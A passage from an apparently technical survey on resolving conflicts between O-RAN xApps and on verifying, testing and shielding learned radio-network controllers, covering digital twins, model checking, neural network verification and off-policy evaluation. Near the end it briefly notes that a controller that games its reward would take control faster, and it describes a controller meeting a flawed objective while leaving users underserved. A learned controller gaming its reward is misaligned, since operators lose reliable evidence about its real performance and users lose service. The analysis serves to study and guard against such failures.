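The product does change, however, if a vendor moves the zero point of its scores. In bargaining theory, zero is what a party gets if the talks fail. If the throughput vendor claims that any rating below 0.5 is worthless and subtracts 0.5 from its scores, the products for 34, 38 and 42 dBm become 0.035, 0.075 and 0.050. The choice then moves from 34 to 38 dBm, which that vendor prefers. A vendor therefore has a reason to exaggerate how badly a compromise would hurt it.

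Thresholds have the same weakness if the vendor sets them. An operator can avoid the problem by calculating utilities from KPIs it measures itself, on a scale it chooses, but then it has to predict those KPIs for settings it has not tried. QACM predicts them with models trained in advance for each xApp. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) points out that such predictions are difficult when radio conditions keep changing.

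### Trying the requests in a digital twin

A conflict manager can also simulate each request and compare the results. Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *COMIX* with two power-control xApps they had trained. One learned to increase the total data rate and the other to increase data delivered per watt. The simulated network had three radio units and 12 moving users.

At every step, a digital twin simulated both proposals and a scoring rule determined which one to use. The team tried five rules, which favored the highest total data rate, the lowest power, the most data per watt, the fewest users below 2 Mbps, and the fewest users below 2 Mbps per watt. They ran 200 simulations of 100 steps each. For comparison, they also let the last request to arrive take effect, which amounted to a random choice.

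All five rules used less power than the random choice, but only the highest-rate rule increased the data rate. Every rule selected the energy xApp's proposals most of the time. Always giving that xApp priority might therefore have saved about as much power without a twin, but the team did not test this.

The energy xApp often wins these conflicts, which can also reduce users' speeds. Its design allows each user's speed to fall to 80% of what the user requested, and the published reward has no term that enforces this minimum.

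A detail of the scoring could defeat its purpose. The two rules that count users below a limit break ties by subtracting

1 / (1 + e^(−p)),

where p is the total power in watts. The term is 0.88 at 2 watts and 0.95 at 3 watts, so the lower power wins. But above about 37 watts, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the three radio units can use up to 240 watts. At those levels the formula no longer favours the lower power.

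COMIX can only accept one request or the other. If the two applications in the power example requested 30 and 42 dBm, it could not choose 34 dBm. The test was also easy for the twin, because the same software was used to train the xApps. Cinemre and colleagues add that simulating every proposal takes time, and they question why an operator would need trained xApps if a twin has to check all their decisions.

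*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* allows compromises and tests what happens when the twin is wrong. In a simulation of seven cells, an energy xApp requests 10 dBm for the central cell and a throughput xApp requests 46. The conflict manager can choose either request or one of 19 evenly spaced values between them. It scores each value as

U = T − w·P,

where T is total throughput in Mbps, P is transmit power in watts and w is the operator's energy weight. The best setting was about 29 dBm with w = 0.1, 23 dBm with w = 1, and 10 dBm with w = 5.

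The team then made the twin overestimate the power of neighbouring cells by up to 10 decibels. Their conflict manager keeps a running average of the gap between the twin's predicted utility and the utility measured on the network. When the gap grows too large, the manager returns to the best setting it has already used on the live network. With the largest error and w = 0.1, this kept total throughput at about 64 Mbps, compared with 53 Mbps for a COMIX-style manager that always relies on the twin's predictions.

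The table averages over all twin errors and energy weights. "Utility lost" is the shortfall from the best setting, as a share of the gap between the best and worst settings. "Targets met" refers to two service targets, minimum throughput and maximum power.

| Method | Utility lost | Targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with fallback | 1.7% | 74% |
| Always the energy request | 4.6% | 100% |
| Always the midpoint | 5.3% | 50% |
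| Twin without fallback | 15.9% | 72% |
| Always the throughput request | 66.5% | 50% |

Trusting an unreliable twin lost more utility than following either of two fixed rules that use no twin. The ranking depends on the measure, since always granting the energy request met every target. The fallback's advantage may be somewhat overstated because the team chose the fallback's threshold using the same runs that it reports. Each run also began with ten steps in which the twin was accurate, so the manager had a good setting to return to.

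### A scheduler that turns applications on and off

Cinemre and colleagues train a scheduler to choose which xApps may run, without changing the xApps' decisions. Their simulated network had four radio units and 16 users. One xApp set transmit power and the other assigned resource blocks, and both had the objective of maximising the total data delivered.

Running the two xApps together reduced performance in every scenario, by 5% with light traffic and slow users and by 16% with heavy traffic and fast users. The power xApp could raise the power of blocks that carried no data, while the other xApp could give a user many blocks that had little power. Each had trained with the other resource divided equally, so neither had learned to handle changes in how the other xApp divided it.

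Once a second, the scheduler chooses which xApps to activate, based on the average user speed and the amount of arriving traffic. It learns by an actor-critic method, which trains two neural networks together. The actor makes the choice, and the critic predicts the reward. Choices that yield more reward than predicted become more likely.

In the first of two versions the team tried, the scheduler could use either trained xApp or both, and when it turned one off, that xApp's last settings stayed in place. This version did better than running both xApps all the time but worse than running just one. Every simulation began with an equal division of power and blocks, so a scheduler that left a single xApp on throughout would have matched that xApp's result, but the scheduler apparently did not learn this simple policy.

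The second version added two basic xApps that divide power or blocks equally, and the scheduler picked one xApp for each task. This version delivered more data than any other arrangement, including either trained xApp alone. Equal division probably helped because it recreated the conditions in which the trained xApps had learned.

This approach needs no twin during operation and no changes to the vendors' xApps. However, Kwon and Zhang, in *Open RAN Conflict Agents*, object that it assumes the scheduler was trained on all possible network conditions. Both xApps also had the same goal, so the experiment gives little evidence about conflicts between energy and throughput. To resolve those, an engineer would have to decide how heavily the scheduler's reward penalizes energy use, which brings all the difficulties of weighted rewards.

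### Merging the applications

Another approach is to train the applications together or replace them with one. In *team learning*, xApps share their planned actions and learn to cooperate. This method improved throughput and reduced packet loss in earlier simulations, but Cinemre and colleagues doubt that competing vendors could train their products jointly.

*xApp distillation*, which Erdol and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no joint training. It uses several trained xApps as teachers for a single neural network, the student, which then performs all their tasks. The student can learn from every teacher, whereas a priority rule discards the output of the xApp with lower priority. Because the student is then the only controller, no two xApps can send contradictory commands.

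Their goals still conflict, and training has to resolve the conflict. If a student learned the average of the two ratings in the power example, it would choose 30 dBm, as the largest-sum rule does. The operator could no longer change that rule by editing a setting, because the rule would be part of the trained model.

According to Cinemre and colleagues, the method also needs good teachers and a lot of data collected under varied conditions. Kwon and Zhang add that it gives up the modularity of O-RAN, and that operators would have to repeat the distillation as conditions change. They would probably also have to repeat it whenever a vendor updated one of the original xApps. If the student failed, it could be hard to tell which vendor was responsible.

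### ORCA's language-model agents

ORCA, the system that Kwon and Zhang propose, gives a language model a narrower job, which is to estimate how strongly each parameter affects each KPI in conditions the system has not met before. It works in four steps:

1. From logs of a known environment, the system uses SHAP to calculate how much each parameter contributes to each KPI.
2. When traffic, signal quality or other conditions change enough, the language model writes the KPI as a formula, looks up relevant theory and standards, and estimates how each parameter's influence has shifted.
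3. When an xApp requests a change, ordinary code predicts the effect.
4. The code accepts or rejects the change according to the operator's thresholds and priorities.

The prediction in the third step is

change in KPI ≈ (φ / ε)·Δ,

where φ is the parameter's estimated influence on the KPI, ε is how far the parameter typically moves, and Δ is the requested change. Suppose a typical 2-decibel change in power moves a cell's throughput by 12 Mbps. A request to cut power by 3 decibels would then cost about 18 Mbps, and an operator with a limit of 10 would refuse it. On a quiet night the influence might be only a sixth as large, so the same cut would cost 3 Mbps and go ahead.

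The language model takes about 33 seconds, so it runs on the non-real-time RIC. The final decision takes less than a millisecond.

Kwon and Zhang tested the estimates in 32 unfamiliar simulated environments with two base stations and up to 100 users. Cosine error measures whether the parameters have the right relative importance, and NRMSE measures errors in their size.

| Method | Cosine error | NRMSE |
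|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.024 | 0.105 |
| Extrapolation from two known environments | 0.061 | 0.589 |
| Language model without guided steps | 0.103 | 0.300 |

This test used SHAP values from models trained on simulated data as the correct answers. It therefore shows that ORCA can reproduce another model's explanation, which is weaker evidence than correctly predicting how a network would respond.

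Kwon and Zhang illustrate ORCA's decisions with individual scenarios. In one, a throughput xApp requested more power and more resource blocks while a second xApp's objective was to keep delay low. PACIFISTA accepted both changes, and a prediction-based method refused both. ORCA allowed the extra power but refused the extra blocks, which the delay-sensitive slice needed. Such partial decisions are useful, but a few chosen examples don't show how often ORCA decides correctly.

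The prediction formula assumes that a KPI changes linearly, but in the seven-cell simulation, total throughput first fell and then partly recovered as power rose. The formula also uses the size of each influence but not its direction, so another part of the system has to determine whether a change of 18 Mbps is a gain or a loss.

The operator's thresholds and priorities, not the language model, still determine the trade-off between energy and throughput, so better estimates would not correct a badly chosen rule.

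### Leaving a conflict alone

Some conflicts do little harm, and intervening also causes losses. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) proposes comparing the expected loss if nobody intervenes with the loss that would remain after intervention plus the loss caused by intervening. If a conflict would reduce utility by 10 units, and a fix would reduce it by 3 and still leave a loss of 8 from the conflict, the manager should do nothing, because the total loss with the fix would be 11.

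*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) places a similar decision step between the software that detects conflicts and the software that resolves them. In simulation, this step intervened 30% less often than a fixed-priority rule and achieved better KPIs, which suggests that some of the rule's interventions were unnecessary or harmful.

### Many applications from several vendors

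Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, reviewed 106 papers on these problems. They cite industry sources that expect "potentially hundreds of xApps" in dense networks and count more than 50 independent vendors building commercial xApps and rApps. Most of the experiments described here resolved conflicts between two applications, and the scheduler's largest test had four.

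Adding applications affects each rule differently. A fixed ranking stays easy to apply, but it may rarely favor applications near the bottom. Under the largest-product rule, a zero rating from one application eliminates an option, however highly the others rate it. If a twin has to consider accepting or refusing each of ten requests, there are 1,024 combinations, and the near-real-time RIC has at most a second to decide.

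None of these experiments used xApps from several real vendors; the researchers built or simulated the xApps themselves. In COMIX, for example, both xApps received the same measurements and chose from the same kinds of action, so the team did not have to reconcile two vendors' data formats, timing or scales.

Some tests have come closer to real conditions. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* mentions a demonstration in which an energy-saving rApp and a traffic-steering xApp ran on a multi-vendor platform. It showed that the two need careful coordination to avoid harming users, which is stronger evidence of the problem than of any particular solution. Another team detected and resolved direct conflicts using software-defined radios and open-source network software. Their test confirmed that a conflict manager can work during operation, but it also showed that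 simple rules are limited when both applications pursue something the operator wants.

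## Checking a controller before it is deployed

A conflict manager can act only on the settings that controllers request, so an operator also needs evidence about each controller before it reaches a live network. Engineers can try to prove that a controller always has some property, or they can run it and record what happens. Proof gives the stronger guarantee, but so far it has worked only for small or simplified systems.

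### Proving properties of a cell-switching policy

Model checking software exhaustively examines a model of a system, made up of the system's possible states and the moves between them. In *probabilistic* model checking, each move also has a rate or probability, so the software can calculate how likely an outcome is. *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (Metere, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the probabilistic model checker PRISM to analyse a policy for an xApp that switches cells between active and standby.

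Their model has three cells and nine devices, such as sensors, all in fixed positions. Each device is on or off and has a connection to one cell or to none. Each cell is active or on standby and can serve up to five devices. The policy has four rules:

- A device that switches on joins a random active cell that covers it and has room.
- If no such cell exists, the device wakes a random standby cell that covers it.
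- If that also fails, the device goes without service.
- A cell that is serving no devices goes on standby.

Devices switch on and off at random moments. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the probability that a move happens within time t is

1 − e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate of the move. In the basic set-up, a device stays on for 100 time units on average (λ = 0.01) and off for 10 (λ = 0.1).

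The team used PRISM to calculate energy use and availability. Energy use is the long-run average power, where an active cell draws 1 unit and a standby cell 0.01. Availability is the probability that a device which is on but unconnected gets a connection within t time units, starting from the least favourable state. For device 4, the property in PRISM's language is

filter(min, P=? [F<=t ue4_rc>0], ue4_on & ue4_rc=0).

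The cells drew 2.27 units on average, about 24% less than if all three were always active. Seven of the devices had about a 97% chance of connecting within four time units, even from the worst state. Devices 4 and 7 had just under a 50% chance of connecting within 20 time units. Only cell 3 covers them, and it has room for five of the six devices in its range. If the other five are connected, device 4 has to wait for one to switch off, which takes 20 time units on average.

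When the team raised each cell's capacity to six, device 4 was also very likely to connect within four time units, and cell 1 was almost never active. At a capacity of four, energy use rose and device 8, which only cell 2 covers, also had poor service. These isolated devices get good service only when their cell's capacity is at least the number of devices in its range.

The result also suggests that the policy could be improved by moving connected devices, which the current rules never do. For example, device 1 can use either cell 1 or cell 3, so moving it to cell 1 would free a place in cell 3 for device 4.

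A pass in PRISM shows that the rules have the stated property for this layout, provided that devices switch on and off at the assumed rates. Metere and colleagues assume that a learned xApp would supply these rates, but they do not model the xApp. In their survey, Lu and colleagues list a PRISM study as their only example of formal verification and point out that it does not check the trained weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's decisions. If a trained controller departs from the modelled rules in some rare state, the proof does not cover its decision there.

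Adding devices quickly makes the model too large to check exhaustively. Each device has up to eight states, because it is on or off and is connected to one of three cells or to none. Nine devices have up to 8⁹, or about 134 million, combinations of states, and a tenth device multiplies that number by eight. Many of these combinations cannot occur, but the growth is still a problem. PRISM can instead sample random runs of the model, which is called statistical model checking. Sampling works on larger models, but it gives approximate answers and does not suit long-run averages.

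### Proving bounds on a trained network

Neural network verification works on the trained controller itself. It aims to prove a statement of the form

for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a permitted set Y.

The slicing xApp that Soundrarajan and colleagues studied receives each user's bit rate, packet count and queue length, then sets the number of resource blocks for each of three slices. For a cell with 50 blocks, an engineer might want to prove this property:

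if 10,000 ≤ q ≤ 20,000 and every other input is within its normal range, then n ≥ 10,

where q is the number of bytes waiting in the delay-sensitive slice and n is the number of blocks the controller gives that slice.

Testing cannot establish this property because the inputs are practically continuous. With six users and three measurements each, trying ten values per measurement would take 10¹⁸ tests and still miss the values in between. Verification tools instead analyze whole regions of inputs.

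A quick way to do this is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Suppose a made-up network has two inputs, a queue q between 10 and 20 kilobytes and a broadband rate b between 0 and 4 Mbps, and calculates

h₁ = max(0, q − b), h₂ = max(0, q − 2b), n = 10 + h₁ − h₂.

Here h₁ lies between 6 and 20, and h₂ between 2 and 20. The quick method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives only n ≥ −4 and does not prove that n ≥ 10. Those two values cannot occur together, and the property does hold, because n always equals 10 + b. The quick method never proves a false property, but it can fail to prove one that holds, as it does here.

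An exact method has to account for how the network's parts interact. Each max(0, …) unit is either active or outputs zero. Once a solver assumes one of these states for every unit, the network becomes a linear formula, which the solver can search for an input that breaks the property. Reluplex and Marabou, two tools that *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites, use this approach. A network with 30 such units has up to about a billion combinations of states, and one with 300 has up to about 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most combinations early, but in the worst case the number they must check still grows exponentially with the number of units.

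In the slicing xApp, a second neural network, an autoencoder, compresses the measurements before they reach the controller. A proof about queue lengths has to cover both networks, because a range of compressed values does not correspond to any simple range of queue lengths.

The example property also covers only one decision. An operator wants the queue to stay short for hours, and each decision changes the queue that the next one starts with. Proving this directly requires a model of how the network responds, plus a copy of the controller for every decision. The xApp acts every 250 milliseconds, so it makes 240 decisions a minute. If the controller has 300 units, the solver has to handle 72,000 active-or-zero choices to cover that minute.

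Engineers can sometimes prove that if a queue is below its limit before the controller makes a decision, it will also be below the limit afterwards. A queue that starts below the limit then stays below it, however many decisions follow. But the proof relies on a model of the radio channel and a bound on arriving traffic, and either may be wrong on the real network.

Probabilistic methods estimate how often a property fails instead of proving that it never does. Soundrarajan and colleagues note that these methods scale better but give weaker guarantees. For example, if 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. That bound still allows up to 14 violations an hour at 14,400 decisions an hour, and it applies only if live inputs resemble the sample. For use in operation, the team chose a faster check based on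 decision trees.

### Offline validation and emulators

Most evidence about RAN controllers comes from running them. Bonati and colleagues explain that O-RAN requires offline validation and testing, which should confirm that a control strategy does not cause inefficiency, outages or unfairness to subscribers. Engineers then have to decide how to measure unfairness, how much of it is acceptable and which traffic to test.

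An emulator such as Colosseum runs real base-station software, so it can expose message-handling and timing faults that a simpler simulator leaves out. In the seven-station test by Bonati and colleagues, each broadband user normally requested 4 Mbps and each delay-sensitive user 89.3 kbps. In a traffic pattern the xApp had not been trained on, every user requested 1.5 Mbps, about 17 times the usual rate for delay-sensitive users. The xApp still adapted its settings to give users the resources they requested.

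Passing that test shows that the xApp can handle one pattern quite unlike its training data. It is weaker evidence that the xApp can handle a failed neighbouring cell or a stadium crowd. Bonati and colleagues acknowledge that data from research platforms falls far short of the scale and diversity of production networks.

A pass also applies only to the version that engineers tested. The online training that improved this xApp changed its policy. An operator that allows such updates on a live network has to repeat the tests after each one or accept that the earlier results describe a different controller. The profiles from PACIFISTA's sandbox likewise apply only to the version tested.

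### Estimating a policy from logs

An operator's logs show how the network performed under its existing controller. *Off-policy evaluation* uses them to estimate how a different controller would have performed. *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024) calls the existing policy the logging policy, π_b, and the new one the evaluation policy, π_e. A standard estimate of the new policy's average reward is

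V = (1/N)·Σ [π_e(a|x) / π_b(a|x)]·r,

where N is the number of records, x is the situation in each record, a the action taken and r the reward. Each π is the probability that a policy takes that action in that situation. The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often.

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 similar situations in which a phone could move to another cell. The old policy moved 10% of the phones. Those phones then averaged 6 Mbps, while the phones that stayed averaged 4 Mbps. The new policy would move 80%, so each record of a move counts 0.8/0.1 = 8 times and each record of a phone that stayed counts 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 times. The new policy's estimated average is therefore 5.6 Mbps, compared with 4.2 Mbps under the old policy.

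The estimate becomes unreliable when the old policy rarely took the new policy's preferred action. If the old policy had moved 1% of the phones, ten records would each count 80 times, and a few lucky ones could decide the result. If it had never moved any, the logs would contain no evidence about moving them. This problem is common because traditional handover rules use fixed thresholds, so they always act the same way in the same conditions.

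The problem is worse for sequences of decisions because the ratios multiply. A run of ten moves would have a weight of 8¹⁰, or about a billion, and would occur under the old policy only once in ten billion runs.

*2OffRAN* (2025) trains a handover controller on performance data from networks running established handover algorithms, along with records of which base station served each phone. It also trains a neural network to predict how the radio access network responds to handover decisions, so engineers can test the controller against this model before deployment. As with any model trained on logs, this model's predictions are least reliable where the new controller's decisions differ most from those of the algorithms that produced the data.

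Conservative evaluation reduces the risk of approving a controller because of a lucky sample. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* proposes setting aside part of the data and resampling it many times to find a lower bound on the new policy's performance. In the handover example, a lower bound of 4.8 Mbps would justify deployment but 3.9 Mbps would not, even with the same central estimate of 5.6 Mbps. Passing this test shows that the estimated improvement is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample. The test does not address actions missing from the log, because resampling cannot add them.

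### How accurate is a digital twin?

A digital twin lets engineers try actions that are missing from the logs. Research on twins for O-RAN is active. *ONDT* (2026), for example, is a modular twin for experiments with xApps and rApps. *OpenTwin* (Hossen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed accuracy figures, for a twin built around an open-source simulator.

The digital twin uses a learned model to estimate which simulator settings, such as bandwidth and packet size, would produce the KPIs seen in the real network. A second program corrects the simulator's output based on the simulator's recent errors. If those errors grow too large, the twin estimates the settings again.

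The first version of the paper reported up to 96% accuracy in mirroring real KPIs, but the "real" KPIs in that experiment also came from a simulator. Lu and colleagues cite this result in their survey. The current version of the paper reports a wider set of tests.

| Network the twin mirrored | Conditions | Average or median KPI error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, seven sizes | Before correction | 14.4% to 34.9% |
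| Simulated, seven sizes | After correction | 2.7% to 6.5% |
| Separate 5G software, simulated radio channel | Steady traffic, after correction | 0.2% to 4.9% |
| Separate 5G software, simulated radio channel | Changed traffic, after correction | 9.8% to 20.3% |

The third and fourth rows are the harder test, because the twin shares no code with the network it mirrors. One run with an idle cell inflated the errors under changed traffic, since even a small error is large relative to a value near zero. These rows cover only the four KPIs that both systems reported: the number of active users, two measures of resource-block use, and the total data volume. None measures an individual user's speed or delay.

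A twin can also match the KPIs for the wrong reasons. When Hossen and colleagues adjusted the simulator's settings to fit better, the error before correction fell from 18.9% to 10.3%, but only about four of 11 numerical settings moved closer to their true values, and the others moved further away. Accuracy under current settings is therefore limited evidence that a twin will correctly predict the effect of a new action. For example, a cell may be slow because its signal is weak or because it has little bandwidth. A twin that models the wrong cause can reproduce the cell's current speed and still exaggerate how much extra power would help.

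To allow for such errors, OpenTwin adds a margin q on each side of its prediction and approves an action only if the whole range satisfies the operator's limits. After each step, it updates the margin:

q ← q + γ·(e − α),

where e is 1 if the measured result fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, γ is the step size, and α is the permitted share of misses. As in OLLA, rises and falls balance when the miss rate equals α. Under the team's assumptions, this keeps the long-run rate of unsafe approvals at or below α. If α is 0.1, the guarantee allows one unsafe approval in ten steps, which many operators would find too high, although the measured rates were usually far lower.

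The team also tested the margin on radio hardware, with a commercial 5G modem connected by cable through a device that weakens the signal. The operator required at least 30 Mbps, and the margin was 11%. OpenTwin approved reductions in signal strength of up to 30 decibels and rejected reductions of 35 and 40. When the team applied the rejected changes anyway, the data rate stayed just above 30 Mbps with the 35-decibel reduction and fell below it with the 40-decibel one.

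A cautious check blocks some safe actions and loses the energy they would have saved. In a separate test without radio hardware, with α = 0.30, OpenTwin approved 47% of the safe actions and captured 40% of the possible energy saving. Of the actions it approved, 92.3% were safe. Approval in the twin is therefore useful evidence that an action is safe, but an operator with strict commitments might not accept it alone.

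The simulator is also slow. It took about 123 seconds to simulate eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones. At that rate, simulating one five-hour night would take more than three days. The measurements imply that doubling both the cells and the phones makes the simulation about 4.4 times slower, so such a twin is better suited to short tests than to simulating a season of overnight energy saving.

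### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the new controller receives live measurements and makes decisions, but only the existing controller's decisions take effect. Engineers record the new controller's decisions and look for late responses, invalid settings, broken limits and decisions that differ from the existing controller's. Lu and colleagues consider this a more realistic test of the software and its inputs than a digital twin. Passing this test shows that the controller can process real measurements in time and that its individual decisions look acceptable.

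A shadow run cannot show what an unapplied action would have done. Suppose a new energy controller recommends putting cell 12 to sleep at midnight, but the existing controller keeps it awake. The log does not show whether neighbouring cells would have given the phones in cell 12 good service, or how much energy they would have used to carry the phones' traffic.

The effect accumulates over time. At 12:15 the new controller receives data showing that cell 12 is still awake, and it recommends sleep again. It never has to handle the congestion its first decision might have caused, so the run cannot test whether it would have woken the cell in time. The two controllers could agree on 98% of their decisions and still produce very different results over a night, if the other 2% are the decisions to put cells to sleep.

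Operators can follow a shadow run with a partial deployment. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work in which the existing controller stays in place while the learned one gradually takes over in selected situations. This shows the effects of the learned controller's actions, but any mistakes affect real users.

### Faults that appear only on real equipment

Simulators often treat decisions as instantaneous. You et al. criticise earlier work on learned link adaptation for ignoring computing time, delayed acknowledgements and retransmissions. Their controller takes about 0.5 milliseconds to choose a modulation and coding scheme, which fits within a 1-millisecond 4G slot but spans eight of the shortest 5G slots. When they simulated an earlier controller with decision delays, its throughput fell as the delay grew.

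The interface between a controller and a base station can also fail. Hossen and colleagues tested a release of OpenAirInterface, a widely used open-source 5G system, and found that it confirmed control commands without carrying them out. An xApp could therefore receive confirmation that a cell was asleep while the cell was still running at full power. The team also checked the scheduler's behavior in another supplier's base-station software and found that it allocated exactly the number of resource blocks commanded.

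Connecting this second supplier's software and the radio hardware exposed seven defects in how the parts communicated. Five could not have appeared with equipment from a single vendor. Several crashed the RIC or an xApp. In another, the base station applied a change, but the RIC reported to the xApp that the change had not been applied. A controller that passes every test on one vendor's platform could still fail on a mixed network for reasons unrelated to its policy.

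These results measure errors in KPIs, timing and messages, but not the service that users lose when a controller trained in a simulator moves to a commercial network. Published figures for that loss are hard to find. Lu and colleagues also describe the evidence for digital twins across multiple sites and vendors as limited.

### Would any of these checks catch a wrong objective?

Suppose an operator wants at least 95% of users to get 5 Mbps overnight, but an engineer rewards the controller for saving energy while the *average* speed in each cell stays above 5 Mbps. The controller learns to put cells to sleep, leaving a fifth of users below 5 Mbps. It still meets the target the engineer wrote, so it will pass any check against that target alone.

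| Check | Could it reveal the slow users? |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | Yes, if the model includes individual users' speeds and someone writes a property about them |
| Neural network verification | Not by bounding the controller's outputs alone |
| Emulator | Yes, if engineers record each user's speed |
| Off-policy evaluation | Only if the logs contain individual speeds and enough similar actions |
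| Digital twin | Only if it predicts individual speeds accurately |
| Shadow run | No, because users experience the existing controller's decisions |

A check can reveal the problem only if someone looks at a measurement that the reward leaves out. Ericsson looked at throughput in its link adaptation tests, and the PRISM study analysed each device separately. The average energy figure in that study looked good, and only the properties for individual devices showed that devices 4 and 7 received poor service.

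Tests won't catch an error in the reward if both come from the same faulty template. For example, an engineer who turns a requirement for 95% of users into a reward based on the cell average will probably test the cell average too. The operator should therefore have someone write the tests from the original request, preferably without seeing the reward.

Independent tests still miss anything that the original request left out. But a person examining the results of an emulator run may notice that the same street loses service every night, even if nobody thought to test for it. A proof is less likely to reveal such a problem, because it covers only the property that someone wrote down.

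## Checking and overriding a controller in operation

A controller that passed every test before release can still go wrong later, because traffic changes, updates arrive and other controllers start sharing its cells. Operators can run checks alongside it, a practice known as run-time assurance. These checks can stop a bad action before it takes effect, but they must finish within the controller's deadline.

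### From measurement to intervention

Suppose a learned controller puts cells to sleep under the overnight energy intent. A full sequence of run-time checks would go as follows:

1. Software measures users' speeds and the load on each cell.
2. It compares the measurements, and the controller's next proposal, with the intent.
3. If the controller proposes to put cell 12 to sleep while cell 7 is congested, the software blocks the proposal or substitutes a safer one.
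4. If bad proposals keep coming, a trusted older controller takes over.
5. The software reinstalls the last version of the learned controller that worked.
6. An engineer deals with whatever remains.

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of checks on controllers' decisions, points out that these checks get only a fraction of the control loop's period, because making the decision and carrying it out take up the rest. The software can also delay an action instead of blocking it, for example by postponing an energy-saving step until a traffic peak has passed.

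*xTRUCE* (2026) reports timings from a radio testbed where four xApps sent deliberately faulty proposals to a checking program. Over 540 rounds, collecting the network's state took at most 0.4 milliseconds and delivering the action took at most 2.4 milliseconds. The check took a median of 13.3 milliseconds, which fits easily into a 250-millisecond loop but exceeds the 10-millisecond loop that is the fastest a near-real-time RIC supports. In the same test, limiting proposals to what the equipment can physically do was not enough, because settings within that range still broke the operator's service limit.

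Another way to save time is to check risky actions more thoroughly than routine ones. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) proposes that a set number of independent validators approve the most critical actions. This takes too long for the near-real-time RIC, which only compares each action with stored limits and passes anything unusual up to the non-real-time RIC. A search for suspicious patterns runs after the action, so it can alert the operator but not prevent harm. The paper acknowledges that protection is weaker in the fast loop, which makes far more decisions.

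### A shield for a sleeping cell

A *shield* is a filter that stops a controller from taking actions that could break a written rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write the rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment from now on". For cell 12, an operator might write

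G(day → awake₁₂),

which means that whenever it is day (here, from 5 a.m.), cell 12 must be awake.

Suppose the controller acts once a minute and a cell needs three minutes to wake. A simple filter that looks only at the present would let the controller put the cell to sleep at 4:59 and discover the breach at 5:00. A shield has to plan ahead. Engineers compute it in advance from the rule and a simplified model of the network:

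1. Mark every state that breaks the rule, such as cell 12 being asleep at 5:00.
2. Mark every state from which no choice of actions is sure to avoid a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to mark.

The shield then permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. In the example, it blocks any command to sleep after 4:56. If the cell is still asleep at 4:57 and the controller proposes to keep it asleep, the shield wakes it.

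A shield can sit in front of the controller and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit behind it and replace any unsafe action it chooses. Either way, the shield treats the controller as a black box (*Follow the STARs*, 2025), so an operator could shield a vendor's xApp without seeing its code.

The shield's guarantee depends on its model of traffic. If the rule is G(busy → awake₁₂) and the model allows traffic to surge at any minute, sleeping is never safe, so the shield keeps the cell awake all night. An engineer could add to the model the assumption that traffic takes at least five minutes to build up, but a delayed train full of passengers could make that assumption false.

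The original shields also enforce only rules that are broken at a definite moment. This excludes "coverage will eventually recover", since coverage could always recover later.

### Two shields for antenna tilt

Ericsson researchers have tried shields on antenna tilt. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with other cells, but it can leave distant phones without coverage. In *Safe RAN control*, Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) simulated 21 cells and 2,000 users. They had no ready-made model of the network, so they built one from the controller's training records by sorting measurements into bands and estimating how each action moved a cell between bands. Their shield blocks an action if the model gives it a 10% probability of leading to a breach.

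With one rule, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6%, leaving nearly a fifth still unsafe. In another comparison, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. A stricter threshold might have prevented more unsafe states, but an approximate model will also miss some. Nikou and colleagues report that the shield raised the total reward by 68.5%, but their totals are positive and the printed reward formula can never produce a positive value.

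The printed rules also show how easily a formal rule can depart from its plain meaning.

| Meaning given in English | Printed formula | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, quality and coverage never all degrade together | G(¬sinrLow ∧ quaHigh ∧ covHigh) | All three are good at every moment |
| The antenna never overshoots, and coverage and quality eventually become high | F covHigh ∧ F quaHigh ∧ F ¬osHigh | Each is good at least once, and overshooting is allowed at other times |

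Here "sinr" is a measure of signal quality, and overshooting ("os") means that a cell's signal reaches too far into other cells. The first formula is much stricter than its description, and the second is looser. These errors may be in the write-up rather than the software, but a shield given either formula would enforce it as written. When no behaviour could satisfy a rule, the team changed the rule by trial and error, which in a real network would mean changing what the operator asked for.

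The other design needs no logical rules. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) defines safe as performing at least as well as a trusted baseline, such as the rule-based program already in use. The learned controller and the baseline each propose an action, a separate model predicts the results, and the shield applies whichever action has the better predicted result. In simulation, the unshielded controller started out much worse than the baseline, while the shielded one stayed close to the baseline from the beginning and soon did slightly better.

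Under this definition of safety, a learned controller can repeat the baseline's faults and still count as safe. For example, if the baseline program leaves a street without signal, a learned controller that does the same would pass.

Aumayr and colleagues also tried handing over control gradually. The baseline decides with probability k, which starts near 1. At regular intervals, the software applies

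k ← max(0, k − d)

if the average reward over the latest episodes is at least as high as over the ones before, and otherwise leaves k alone. As printed, k can never rise, so a controller that has taken over fully keeps control even if service later declines. The decision also rests on the reward. A controller that games its reward would take over faster than an honest one.

### Falling back and rolling back

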